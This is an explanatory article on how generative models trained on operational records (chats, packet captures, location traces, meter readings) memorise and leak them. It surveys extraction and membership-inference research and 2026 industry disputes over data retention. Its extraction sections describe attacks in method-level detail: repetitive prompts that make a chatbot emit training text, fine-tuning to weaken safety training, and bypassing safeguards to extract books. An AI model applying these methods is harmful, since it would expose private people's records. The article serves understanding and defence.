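# Privacy and security risks of generative models trained on sensitive operational data

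## Operational data and how it reaches a generative model

Operational data is the records that an organisation produces in the course of its work, such as network traffic, meter readings, patient notes, transactions and support conversations. A generative model learns from examples and then produces new text, images or numbers that resemble them. Hospitals, banks, telecom operators and utilities now train such models on their own records, because a model trained on a hospital's notes drafts better notes for that hospital, and one trained on normal network traffic can help flag abnormal traffic. Some also use models to generate synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that resemble the real ones and that the organisation hopes to share more freely.

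Training can leave parts of particular records recoverable from a model, an effect researchers call memorisation, even though it does not copy the database into the model. Someone with access to the model, or to synthetic data it produced, may then learn things the organisation never meant to publish. This may harm a person's privacy, expose a company's trade secrets or weaken the security of a physical system such as a power grid.

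### Four kinds of record

A packet capture is a copy of the traffic crossing a network at some point. Each packet has a header, which holds the sender's and receiver's addresses, and a payload, which is the content. Encryption hides most payloads today but leaves addresses, timing and sizes visible, and these often reveal which services an employee used and when she was at her desk. A capture also shows much of the organisation's network, including its machines, the connections between them and often the software they run. Some older industrial protocols send commands unencrypted, so a capture from a factory or a substation can contain the instructions that operate the equipment.

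Conversations with patients or customers are the easiest of these records to read. A clinic's messages contain diagnoses, drugs and the names of relatives, and a bank's support chats describe money troubles and include answers to security questions. Less obviously, these conversations also expose information about the organisation, such as the discounts agents may offer, known faults in a product, or the steps staff use to verify a caller, which would be useful to a fraudster.

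A location trace, or trajectory, is a time-ordered list of positions from a phone, a vehicle or a badge. The place where a person's trace stays overnight is usually their home, and the place where it stays on weekdays is usually their workplace, so the trace can identify them even without a name. Stops at a cancer clinic or a union office can also reveal an illness or union membership that the person might have kept private. Businesses are exposed too, since a delivery fleet's traces would give a competitor its customer list, and those of a security firm's vans would give a burglar the patrol schedule.

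Smart meters record a household's electricity use at short intervals, often of half an hour or less. The usage curve shows when people get up, when the house is empty and sometimes the nightly use of medical equipment. A factory's curve shows when its shifts run. Readings from the grid itself, such as voltages, line loads and switch positions, show where the network runs close to its limits, which would be useful to anyone planning to cause a blackout.

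### From collection to release

Suppose an electricity customer asks in a support chat for more time to pay because she has started chemotherapy and is off work. The chat platform stores the transcript with her account number and the time. Copies go to backups, a quality-review team and an analytics database, so several groups can read it before anyone thinks of training a model on it.

Engineers building a support model might pull a year of chat transcripts and clean them with scripts. The scripts drop duplicates and very short chats, and replace names, phone numbers and card numbers with placeholders. A sentence about chemotherapy stays in the data because nothing in it looks like an identifier.

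Next comes training. The software cuts the transcript into tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Other records can go the same way, with the bytes of a packet, the cells of a map or rounded meter readings as the tokens. A language model takes a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Multiply together the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that really did come next, and the product is the likelihood of the record. The loss expresses the same thing as an average error per token:

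loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i, based on the tokens before it. If a four-token record gets the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, its likelihood is 0.01 and its loss is about 1.15. If the model had assigned each token a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. A low loss means the model predicted the record well, which is a hint that an unusual record was in the training data.

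The model's predictions depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The software computes the gradient on a batch of records, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

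So the customer's chat acts on the model only through the gradient, but it does so again on each pass through the data.

Pre-training is the first and largest round of this, on broad data such as web pages, books and code, and its product is a base model. Few organisations can pay for that with language, though a telecom operator might pre-train a smaller model from scratch on its own traffic. The electricity supplier would more likely take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. A cheap and popular way to do so is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix of weights W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

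W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The adapter, the file that contains these small matrices, then holds whatever the model learned from the supplier's chats.

To generate text, the software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Support staff might see the result as a suggested reply. The supplier might also have the model write 100,000 artificial chats for a software vendor to use in testing, give the adapter to a subsidiary, or put the model on its website as a chatbot. Mistakes are hard to undo by then. If the customer asks the supplier to erase her data, an engineer can delete the transcript in an afternoon, but this doesn't change the weights trained on it, and the supplier no longer controls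 any artificial chats or adapter copies it has given to others.

### Scraped pages, contractors and prompts

Records also enter training without any decision by the organisation that produced them. Developers of base models collect large amounts of text from the public web, and some of it is operational data, such as a network log pasted into a help forum or a configuration file with a password in a public code repository. Contractors such as transcription services and maintenance firms also hold copies of their clients' records, and a loosely worded clause about "improving services" may be all the permission they need to train on them.

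Employees also paste records into AI tools. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports figures from Zscaler, a security company that inspects its customers' internet traffic. Those customers sent 18,033 terabytes to AI and machine-learning applications in 2025, 93% more than the year before. The writing assistant Grammarly received 38% of the data and ChatGPT 21%. Zscaler also counted more than 410 million breaches of data-protection rules in the use of ChatGPT, involving data such as financial records, source code and healthcare data. The volume is notable even though Zscaler sells protection against such breaches and a breach of an automated rule is not a confirmed leak.

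Whether such a prompt ends up in training depends on the provider's terms and the type of account. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*), while users of personal accounts have to opt out. An employee who pastes a patient note into a personal account therefore gives it less protection from use in training than an enterprise account would.

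### How companies reacted in 2026

In 2026 the dispute over prompts began with storage. Some business customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep prompts or outputs. From 9 June 2026 these customers could use Anthropic's most capable models, including Fable 5, only if they accepted storage for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for serious harm or the customer had asked in writing.

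The rule did not allow Anthropic to train on the prompts, but customers still objected. Microsoft restricted internal use, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes some of the objections. A company that adds another holder of its data has to notify its customers and amend contracts, and in regulated industries the law restricts who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, under which the logs stay in the customer's cloud storage and the customer's staff review whatever the automated monitoring flags. In the meantime, eligible customers got zero retention back.

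Two weeks later, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reported that large firms were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of Anthropic's models. The data-analysis company Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise of zero retention, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia kept Anthropic's model for less sensitive tasks and used its own models for internal work. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's model for proprietary cybersecurity work. 李's Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, adds a case close to the grid example. A large US utility gave up a test of Fable on core power infrastructure because Anthropic refused an irrevocable guarantee, but it kept using Anthropic's products in finance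 and human resources. The drug company Novo Nordisk let staff use Claude only with public and general material. Much of this rests on unnamed sources, and Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen did not immediately respond to Reuters.

In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on closely related research, asked whether his private material in OpenAI's coding tool had contributed. OpenAI denied accessing his data, but Mills reported that the company "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. The next day, OpenAI gave the New York Times a more strongly worded statement, according to Smithsonian Magazine, which also quoted Buckmaster as saying, "I do not know whether our data was used."

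The argument depends on metadata, meaning data about how customers use a service rather than what they type. Both companies collect it from business customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI says it does so to understand how people use its services. But 李 reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had acknowledged using some metadata to improve models, including the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Customers cannot easily check what counts as metadata. That is a fair reason for caution, though none of these accounts documents a model reproducing a company's prompts.

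Anthropic's new arrangement had reached public beta by 25 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that conversations stay in storage the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys, and that neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider may train on them. According to 李, Anthropic had kept the right to withdraw the self-storage option, which helps to explain why Palantir held out for something irrevocable.

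Other companies run models on their own machines. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman has long used open models on servers with no internet connection. This avoids sending data to an outside provider, but a model that a company trains on its own records can still reveal them to the staff or customers who use it.

### What can leak

The least that can leak is the fact that a record was in the training data. Determining whether a given record was included is called membership inference. Even this fact can be sensitive. If a model was fine-tuned only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, showing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

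Extraction goes further and recovers the content itself, such as a customer's exact message, a password from a packet capture, or part of someone's route.

A model can also reveal a fact about a person without reproducing any record, for instance by correctly answering that a named customer is having chemotherapy. Such an answer is a leak only if it depends on that person's records. If the model has learnt that most people on a certain drug have a certain disease, it will guess that disease for anyone known to take the drug, including people whose records it never processed. The guess may harm them, but removing their records would not change it. Taking names out of the data does not reliably prevent real leaks. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of protecting prompts and points to attacks that infer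 sensitive information from the context left after de-identification. A chat that mentions chemotherapy, a missed bill and a village with forty houses may identify the customer without a name.

Finally, a model can learn structure that no single record contains. Thousands of captures together show how a company lays out its network, and years of readings show which substations are short of spare capacity. If a model generated only invented packets but they all followed the company's real address scheme, an intruder could learn the network's layout from them, even though no individual had lost any privacy. Protections that work record by record do little against this kind of leak, which may matter most for a utility.

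### What the attacker can reach

How much of this an attacker gets depends largely on their access. The attacker may be a stranger, an employee, a business partner or the software's supplier.

| Access | Who typically has it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Users of a chatbot, recipients of synthetic data | Reading what the model produces, and with a live model, asking again and again |
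| Token probabilities | Developers using some programming interfaces | Computing the loss of any candidate record directly |
| Full weights | Anyone holding a downloaded, shared or stolen copy | Unlimited private testing, gradients, further training |
| Supply of the base model | The developer or distributor of the starting weights | Tampering before fine-tuning begins, and a "before" copy to compare with |
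| Participation in joint training | Another hospital or utility in the same project | Watching the model change during training, and influencing it |

The first three rows are cumulative levels of access, since whoever holds the weights can also compute probabilities and produce outputs. A user who sees only text must sample many replies to estimate how likely the model is to produce a given sentence, whereas one who sees the probabilities can calculate this in one pass. An attacker who has the weights also escapes every control the organisation placed around the model, such as output filters, query limits and logs that might reveal an attack in progress.

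The supplier and the fellow participant are hard to rank against the others because their advantage comes from the training itself. A supplier may never see the finished model, but it can alter the base weights beforehand so that the model memorizes the records more strongly during fine-tuning. If it also hosts the fine-tuning, it receives the records directly and does not need to extract them. In federated training, participants keep their data and share only model updates, but a participant, or the server that combines the updates, may be able to reconstruct the data from an update. The electricity supplier's chatbot could therefore expose the customer's chat to a partner that helped to train it, even if the public could not extract the chat.

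## How models memorise training records and how the records are extracted

A stranger could get the customer's chat about chemotherapy out of the supplier's chatbot only if the model's weights held the chat in some form and the stranger had a practical way to make the model produce it. Researchers call the storing of a record memorisation and its recovery extraction, and treat the two separately. Memorised text that a model outputs must have been in its weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes Cooper and Grimmelmann on this point: "There is nowhere else it could be." But weights can also contain a passage that nobody has yet found a way to extract, so a failed extraction is weak evidence of safety.

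Language models memorise only a minority of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) collects earlier estimates, which range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. The range is wide partly because the estimates depend on how memorisation is measured.

### Measures of memorisation

The most common test for memorisation takes 100 tokens of training text (about 75 words), gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this set-up as the usual one. A passage is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it when given the k tokens that preceded it in training, so k is 50 in this test. The test normally uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so always gives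 the same output for the same prompt.

This test requires the true preceding text, which a developer has and an outsider usually lacks. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats the result as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and the yield of real attacks as a loose lower bound. But the test can also underestimate the risk, because greedy decoding misses some memorised text. For example, a model might give the right token a probability of 0.99 at nine positions of a ten-token account reference, but only 0.4 at the tenth, where a more common token has 0.5. Greedy decoding would always get the tenth token wrong, so the test would count the reference as safe. A chatbot that samples each token in proportion to its probability would produce the whole reference about 37% of the time.

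Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. A passage is (n, p)-discoverable if at least one of n sampled replies to the same prompt contains it with probability p or more. If a single reply contains the passage with probability q, then

chance of at least one appearance in n replies = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

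A string that the model emits on average once per 1,000 queries has q = 0.001. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of seeing it at least once, and 3,000 queries raise that to about 95%. Because q is the product of the token probabilities along the passage, small differences in those probabilities have a large effect on q when the passage is long. A 50-token passage appears in roughly one reply in 200 if each token has a probability of 0.9, and in about 60% of replies if each has a probability of 0.99.

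Some secrets leave a trace too faint to surface in any realistic number of replies. To detect these, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted canaries, which are artificial secrets that an engineer adds to the training data to measure how much a model reveals. One canary read "The random number is 281265017". After training, the researchers computed the probability of every possible nine-digit number in that sentence, sorted the billion candidates from most to least probable and looked up the place of the planted one. That place is its rank, and the exposure of the canary expresses it in bits:

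exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Among a million candidates, a secret that ranks first has an exposure of log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits, which is the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits. A secret that left no trace in the model could rank anywhere, and halfway down the list its exposure is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of candidates that an attacker has to try. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that exposures from different kinds of secret are not comparable, because the maximum depends on the candidate set. A four-digit PIN can never score above 13.3 bits, so at 13 bits an attacker needs only one or two guesses, whereas a nine-digit number with the same exposure still takes more than 100,000.

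The planted number came first among the billion, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Yet a person who typed "The random number is" and accepted the likeliest continuation would not have found it, because the most probable next digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. Carlini and colleagues then wrote a search that always extends the most probable partial number first, and it recovered such a canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. With 30 bits' worth of candidates, the search always worked at exposures above 33 and never below 31. (Values above the maximum arise because the researchers estimated exposure from a smooth curve that they had fitted to a sample of candidates.)

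They also applied the method to two sets of real emails. The first was the training data for Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in emails and had learnt from the messages of millions of users. The team inserted random phrases among a billion training sequences, repeating each between one and 10,000 times. The model showed no measurable memorisation of rare phrases, and even at 10,000 copies the exposure reached only about 10 bits, far too little for extraction. The second set came from the bankrupt energy company Enron, whose emails a US regulator had published. The researchers chose several employees who had sent a credit card or social security number and trained a separate small model on each person's emails. They tested ten such numbers and extracted three in a few hours of computing.

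### What makes a model memorise a record

Repetition is the cause of memorisation that an organisation can most easily reduce. Each copy of a passage produces another gradient that moves the weights in nearly the same direction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the amount of training text a model emits grows log-linearly with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt, so each doubling of one of these factors adds a roughly constant amount. In work reviewed in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained after exact and near duplicates were removed.

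Operational records contain many copies of the same text, which a count of documents would not reveal. A clinician copies the same allergy line from note to note, an email reply quotes the whole thread below it, and every nightly backup of a router's configuration contains the same password. The records differ, but a sensitive string inside them may occur hundreds of times.

A record's share of the training data probably matters as much as the raw number of copies. Carlini and colleagues planted a single canary among 100,000 sentence pairs used to train a translation model, and the model then gave it about 1,000 times the probability of a random alternative. Four copies were enough for complete memorisation. Smart Compose reached the same factor of 1,000 only with 10,000 copies in a billion sequences. In both cases the canary made up about one part in 100,000 of the data. The models were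 very different, so this doesn't establish a general rule, but it suggests why a small company dataset can be riskier per record than the open web.

Several studies in Xiong and colleagues' review found that larger models memorise more and do so faster. Small models can also memorise secrets. The model in the nine-digit experiment stored the canary, although its roughly 600,000 weights were too few to store all five megabytes of its training text.

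Models memorise more sequences the longer they train. They also tend to lose data from early in training unless it is repeated, because later updates overwrite it. The records they retain therefore come disproportionately from the end of training, which is when organisations usually add their own data through fine-tuning.

How text is split into tokens also seems to affect memorisation. Xiong and colleagues cite a finding that models with larger token vocabularies memorise more, especially names, web addresses and uncommon phrases. Larger vocabularies often turn each of these into a single token, so the model needs only one correct prediction to reproduce a whole name.

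A model can fit some rare records only by memorising them. Suppose a hospital's notes include 50,000 patients with diabetes and one with a rare metabolic disorder. The model can learn general patterns about diabetes from many cases, but it has only one example of the disorder. If another patient with the disorder arrives next year, a model that retained the first case will do better than one that did not. Datasets usually contain many of these one-off cases, which together form the "long tail" of the distribution. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorise them to come close to the best achievable accuracy. Under the paper's counterfactual definition, a training algorithm has memorised an example's label if the model gives that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to give it after training without it.

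Nothing in a single example shows whether it is useful. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, describes mislabelled and low-quality samples in the tail as indistinguishable from samples that later improve a prediction. By the same logic, a model treats an account number that someone typed once into a chat much like the rare disorder. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorisation also lets a model combine rare examples to handle cases it has never seen. Feldman's argument explains why a ban on memorisation would reduce accuracy, mostly for unusual patients and customers. It does not show that a model needs any particular phone number, and memorising random digits does not improve any prediction.

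### Memorisation without overfitting

Engineers often assume that a well-trained model has not memorised anything. During training, they track the loss on held-out data, which are records kept out of the training set. At first this loss falls along with the training loss. If it begins to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model has started to overfit, meaning it fits peculiarities of its training set at the expense of new cases. The standard remedy is to stop training at that point.

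Stopping training when the held-out loss is lowest does not prevent memorisation. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a twentieth of their text collection so that it would overfit quickly. The held-out loss was lowest after ten passes through the data, and the canary's exposure peaked at the same point, so memorisation happened while the model was still improving. In a run on a tenth of the collection, exposure was already 3 bits after one pass, which makes the canary eight times as probable as a random number, and 8 bits after three.

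A model can memorise a record while its held-out loss is still falling, because that loss is an average over many records and one memorised string barely changes it. When a training batch contains "281265017", the model at first gives each digit a probability of about one in ten. The loss on those nine tokens is therefore high, and the gradient update makes them more likely. No other record shows what follows the phrase before the number, so the rest of the data doesn't counteract this change. The model can memorise the number with almost no effect on its other predictions, and the same updates also improve its grammar and vocabulary, which lowers the held-out loss.

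Common measures against overfitting fail for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither reduced exposure noticeably. The canary also still ranked first after they rounded every weight to one of 256 values, which cut the model to a quarter of its original size. Differentially private training did work. It limits the effect of each example and adds noise to it.

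### Location traces and the limits of canaries

A canary is a random string unrelated to the model's task, so any memorisation of it is unintended. Much operational data, however, is both private and necessary for the task. A mobility model, for example, has to learn from people's daily routes. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) therefore bases its test on real traces instead of planted canaries.

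They trained models on sets of 2,000 three-day traces to predict a person's next location, using phone records from Shanghai and Shenzhen and app data from a Japanese city. For each training trace, they assembled at least 100 other real traces that had a similar pattern of movement in different places and were not in the training data. They then ranked the training trace against this group by the probability the model assigned to each. Without memorisation, about 10% of training traces should rank in the top tenth of their group. With a simple model, 21.8% did in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 88.9% in the Japanese city, and the training curves showed no overfitting. The Japanese figure may overstate the danger to individuals. That city had more than 30,000 possible locations, so many comparison traces must have passed through places that rarely or never appeared in the training data, and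 the model would have given them low probabilities for that reason alone.

In Shenzhen the models memorised people with regular habits much more strongly than people who moved about unpredictably. This need not contradict the long-tail argument, because the record of a commuter who spends three days between the same two phone masts repeats the same locations. Movements in the Japanese data were far more varied, and the researchers think the models memorised individual traces because they failed to find common patterns. Memorisation can therefore come from too much regularity or too little. An attacker who queried the model with plausible starting points needed fewer attempts to reconstruct the more heavily memorised traces.

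The team also ran the classic test, using one random trace as a canary and 10,000 random alternatives. The canary's exposure did not correlate with how strongly the same models had memorised real people's traces. For one model it was near the bottom of the range for real traces, and for others it was well above most of them. A canary is still useful for passwords and account numbers, which are themselves close to random. For traces, it can make a model seem safer than it is. The same is probably true of household meter readings, because the daily usage curve a model learns to predict is also the information that needs protecting.

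### Why a match is not proof

An apparent extraction is evidence of memorisation only if the model gives the text a higher probability than it would have without training on it. For example, if the supplier's model completes "Thank you for contacting us" with "we aim to reply within two working days", the sentence may well occur in the training chats, but any competent model might also have written it.

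Running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data shows how many apparent extractions are only successful predictions. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the model's cutoff. Given 50 tokens of each, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were ordinary prediction. Exact matches of 50 tokens were much rarer, but nearly all came from memorisation. The rates were 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the later ones, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

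The comparison also gives a formal test. The tester scores the suspect passage, for example by its probability given the preceding text, and scores N control passages in the same way. Then

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 controls scores as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is 1/100. A tester who claims memorisation only when the p-value is 1/100 or lower will wrongly flag at most 1% of passages that were not in the training data. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. At roughly that rate, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the model had demonstrably memorised 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the ten-token ones, although the raw counts were higher for the ten-token ones.

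Some procedures fail this check completely. Earlier researchers searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and took success as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues repeated the search successfully with Llama 2 13B, but it also worked for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

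The test depends on good controls. For an organisation, these would be records of the same type, period and template as the training records, but kept out of training. It would have to check them for passages copied from the training data, because a control that repeats such text scores high, which raises the detection threshold and hides real leaks. A planted canary made of random digits avoids this problem because the chance of guessing it is known in advance.

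Cooper and colleagues also measured how far memorisation and practical extraction can differ. For each of several books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, they used a later book by the same author as a control. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% allowing for small differences. Some of the remaining passages have a probability of around 10⁻²¹. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to see one of them, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractably memorised only if it beats the controls and also appears within a realistic number of queries. This distinction helps a company estimate what strangers can extract from a chatbot. It is less reassuring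 if someone else has the weights, because they can compare candidate texts without waiting for the model to generate them.

### How extraction methods developed

The first large demonstration of extraction from a language model came in 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text with the model, ranked the samples by how likely each was to be memorised, and checked the highest-ranked ones. This ranking is a form of membership inference. Low loss suggests memorisation, but repetitive text, such as one word repeated many times, also has low loss. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's loss with that of a second model, or with the size of the text after ordinary file compression, which shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing. Passages that GPT-2 predicted easily but that scored as complex on the other measure were good candidates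 for memorised text.

According to Xiong and colleagues, the method recovered hundreds of memorised passages. To confirm that a suspected passage was memorised, researchers in this line of work looked it up in a search engine, using the public internet as a stand-in for the training set. An attacker trying to extract a supplier's private chats cannot do that, and would have to rely on the ranking or test the result another way, for instance by ringing an extracted phone number.

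Chatbots are harder to attack this way because their developers train them to answer questions rather than continue documents, so the opening of a record no longer reliably brings out the rest. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that an unusual repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and output up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as in ordinary use. During pre-training, the end of one document is often followed by the start of an unrelated one. The researchers hypothesise that the request put the model in a similar position, where it produces high-probability text, much of it memorised. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of web text. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

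Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found in *Retracing the Past* that a sustained run of high entropy in a model's predictions precedes memorised text. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. Their "confusion-inducing attacks" search for inputs that produce this high-entropy state, and they extracted more training text than earlier methods without prior knowledge of that text. For models with safety training, the researchers first used further training to weaken the safety training. That step requires more access than a chat window gives, but anyone who holds the weights can do it.

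### Records that a model remembers only in part

All these attacks fail to recover a passage in full once the model produces a wrong token. If a model would reproduce a customer's reference number except for one digit, greedy decoding produces a wrong number and may drift further from there. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), Chen and Shokri count such errors by feeding the model a training passage and checking at each position whether the right token is its top choice, given the true text so far. A passage with no errors is memorised in the ordinary sense, while a ten-token passage with one error needs only one correction to be recovered in full.

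Their attack, membership decoding, tries to make that correction while the text is being generated. At each step it compares the probability p that the target model gives to a token with the probability r that a small reference model gives to it. With the setting they used throughout, the score is

score = 2p / (1.5r + 0.5)

Suppose the target model gives a common token a probability of 0.5 and the correct digit 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.01. Greedy decoding picks the common token. Membership decoding scores the common token at 0.71 and the digit at 1.55, so it picks the digit, which has a much higher probability under the target model than under the reference model. The constant 0.5 prevents the attack from picking implausible tokens. If the attacker simply divided p by r, a token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 would win with a ratio of 1,000, but the formula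 gives it a score of only 0.004. When Chen and Shokri tried the plain ratio, it recovered almost nothing.

They tested the attack on 7,000 training passages from seven sources, using a ten-token suffix and Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The model ranked every token first in 10.5% of the passages and made one or two errors in 18.7%. Membership decoding recovered 9.1% of the passages with one error and 0.2% of those with two, while greedy decoding by definition recovers neither. But membership decoding also got wrong about one in eight of the passages that greedy decoding gets right, because at some step it changed a token that was already correct. Going by these averages, an attacker who used it alone would recover slightly less than with greedy decoding, so the gain comes from running both.

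Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% of passages as partially memorised, which goes too far. Most of these had three or more errors in ten tokens, and a good language model gets many tokens right in text it has never seen. They did not compare this with the model's error rate on similar unseen passages, which Cooper and colleagues show to be necessary. Chen and Shokri also found code especially vulnerable, with more than 40% of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub reproduced in full, but the same caution applies because code is unusually predictable. The successful corrections are firmer evidence because they depend on a difference between two models.

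The attack needs a reference model with the same tokenizer as the target, and the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which some commercial APIs return. A reference model with 70 million parameters was enough to attack a target with 12 billion. A provider that returns fewer probabilities, or none, removes much of the signal the attack uses.

### Books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether commercial products would reproduce long passages with all their filters in place. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave four models the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. They measured the share of the book's words that appeared in the right order in near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, which excludes scattered phrases and plot summaries. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*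 were as follows.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Cost of the continuation queries | Safeguards bypassed to begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

These figures do not show which models memorise more, because the researchers used different settings for each model and report a single run per model and book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal as much as its memorisation. The team recovered more text when it restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals.

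The interfaces gave no token probabilities, so the researchers could not run the kind of matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues later formalised. They relied instead on the length of the reproduced text, since a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of consecutive words of a novel by chance. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and could not get any of them to continue even its opening.

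The team recovered far more text from *Harry Potter* than from most of the other books. It tested eleven books still in copyright and two older ones, mostly titles that another model was already known to have memorised heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. However, the team extracted at least 94% of four books, two of them in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Famous novels appear online in many copies and quotations, and this repetition helped the models memorise them. One customer's chat is not repeated online in this way, but a company may train its model several times over on a few thousand records that include it.

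## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Even if the supplier's chatbot never reproduces the customer's chat about chemotherapy, someone who already has a copy, such as a former partner who shared her email account, could try to find out whether the supplier trained on it. In this attack, called membership inference, the attacker uses the model's behaviour to judge whether a candidate record was in the training data, or to score many candidates and rank them.

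### The membership game

Researchers define the task as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger picks a record and tosses a coin to decide whether to include it in the training data. The challenger then trains a model and gives the attacker the record and query access to the model. The attacker, who may also have similar data, must guess whether the record was included. Random guessing succeeds half the time, and the attacker can do better only by finding some effect that training on the record had on the model.

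*Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) describes a version of the membership test that takes less computation because it uses an existing model and requires no retraining. The challenger draws one record from the model's training data and a fresh one from the same population, then flips a coin to choose which one to show the attacker.

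In both versions the attacker receives the complete record, so someone who knows only that the customer contacted the supplier in March cannot run the test. The attack uses the probabilities the model assigns to the record's tokens and does not require the model to output the record. A filter that removes personal details from the chatbot's replies therefore does not stop an attacker who can read those probabilities.

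### When the bare answer does harm

If an electricity supplier trained its model on every customer chat from 2025, a former partner who tests a copy of a customer's chat learns from a positive result only that she wrote to the supplier, which the copy already proves. Membership in the training data becomes sensitive when the organisation chose the records for a reason that does not appear in them.

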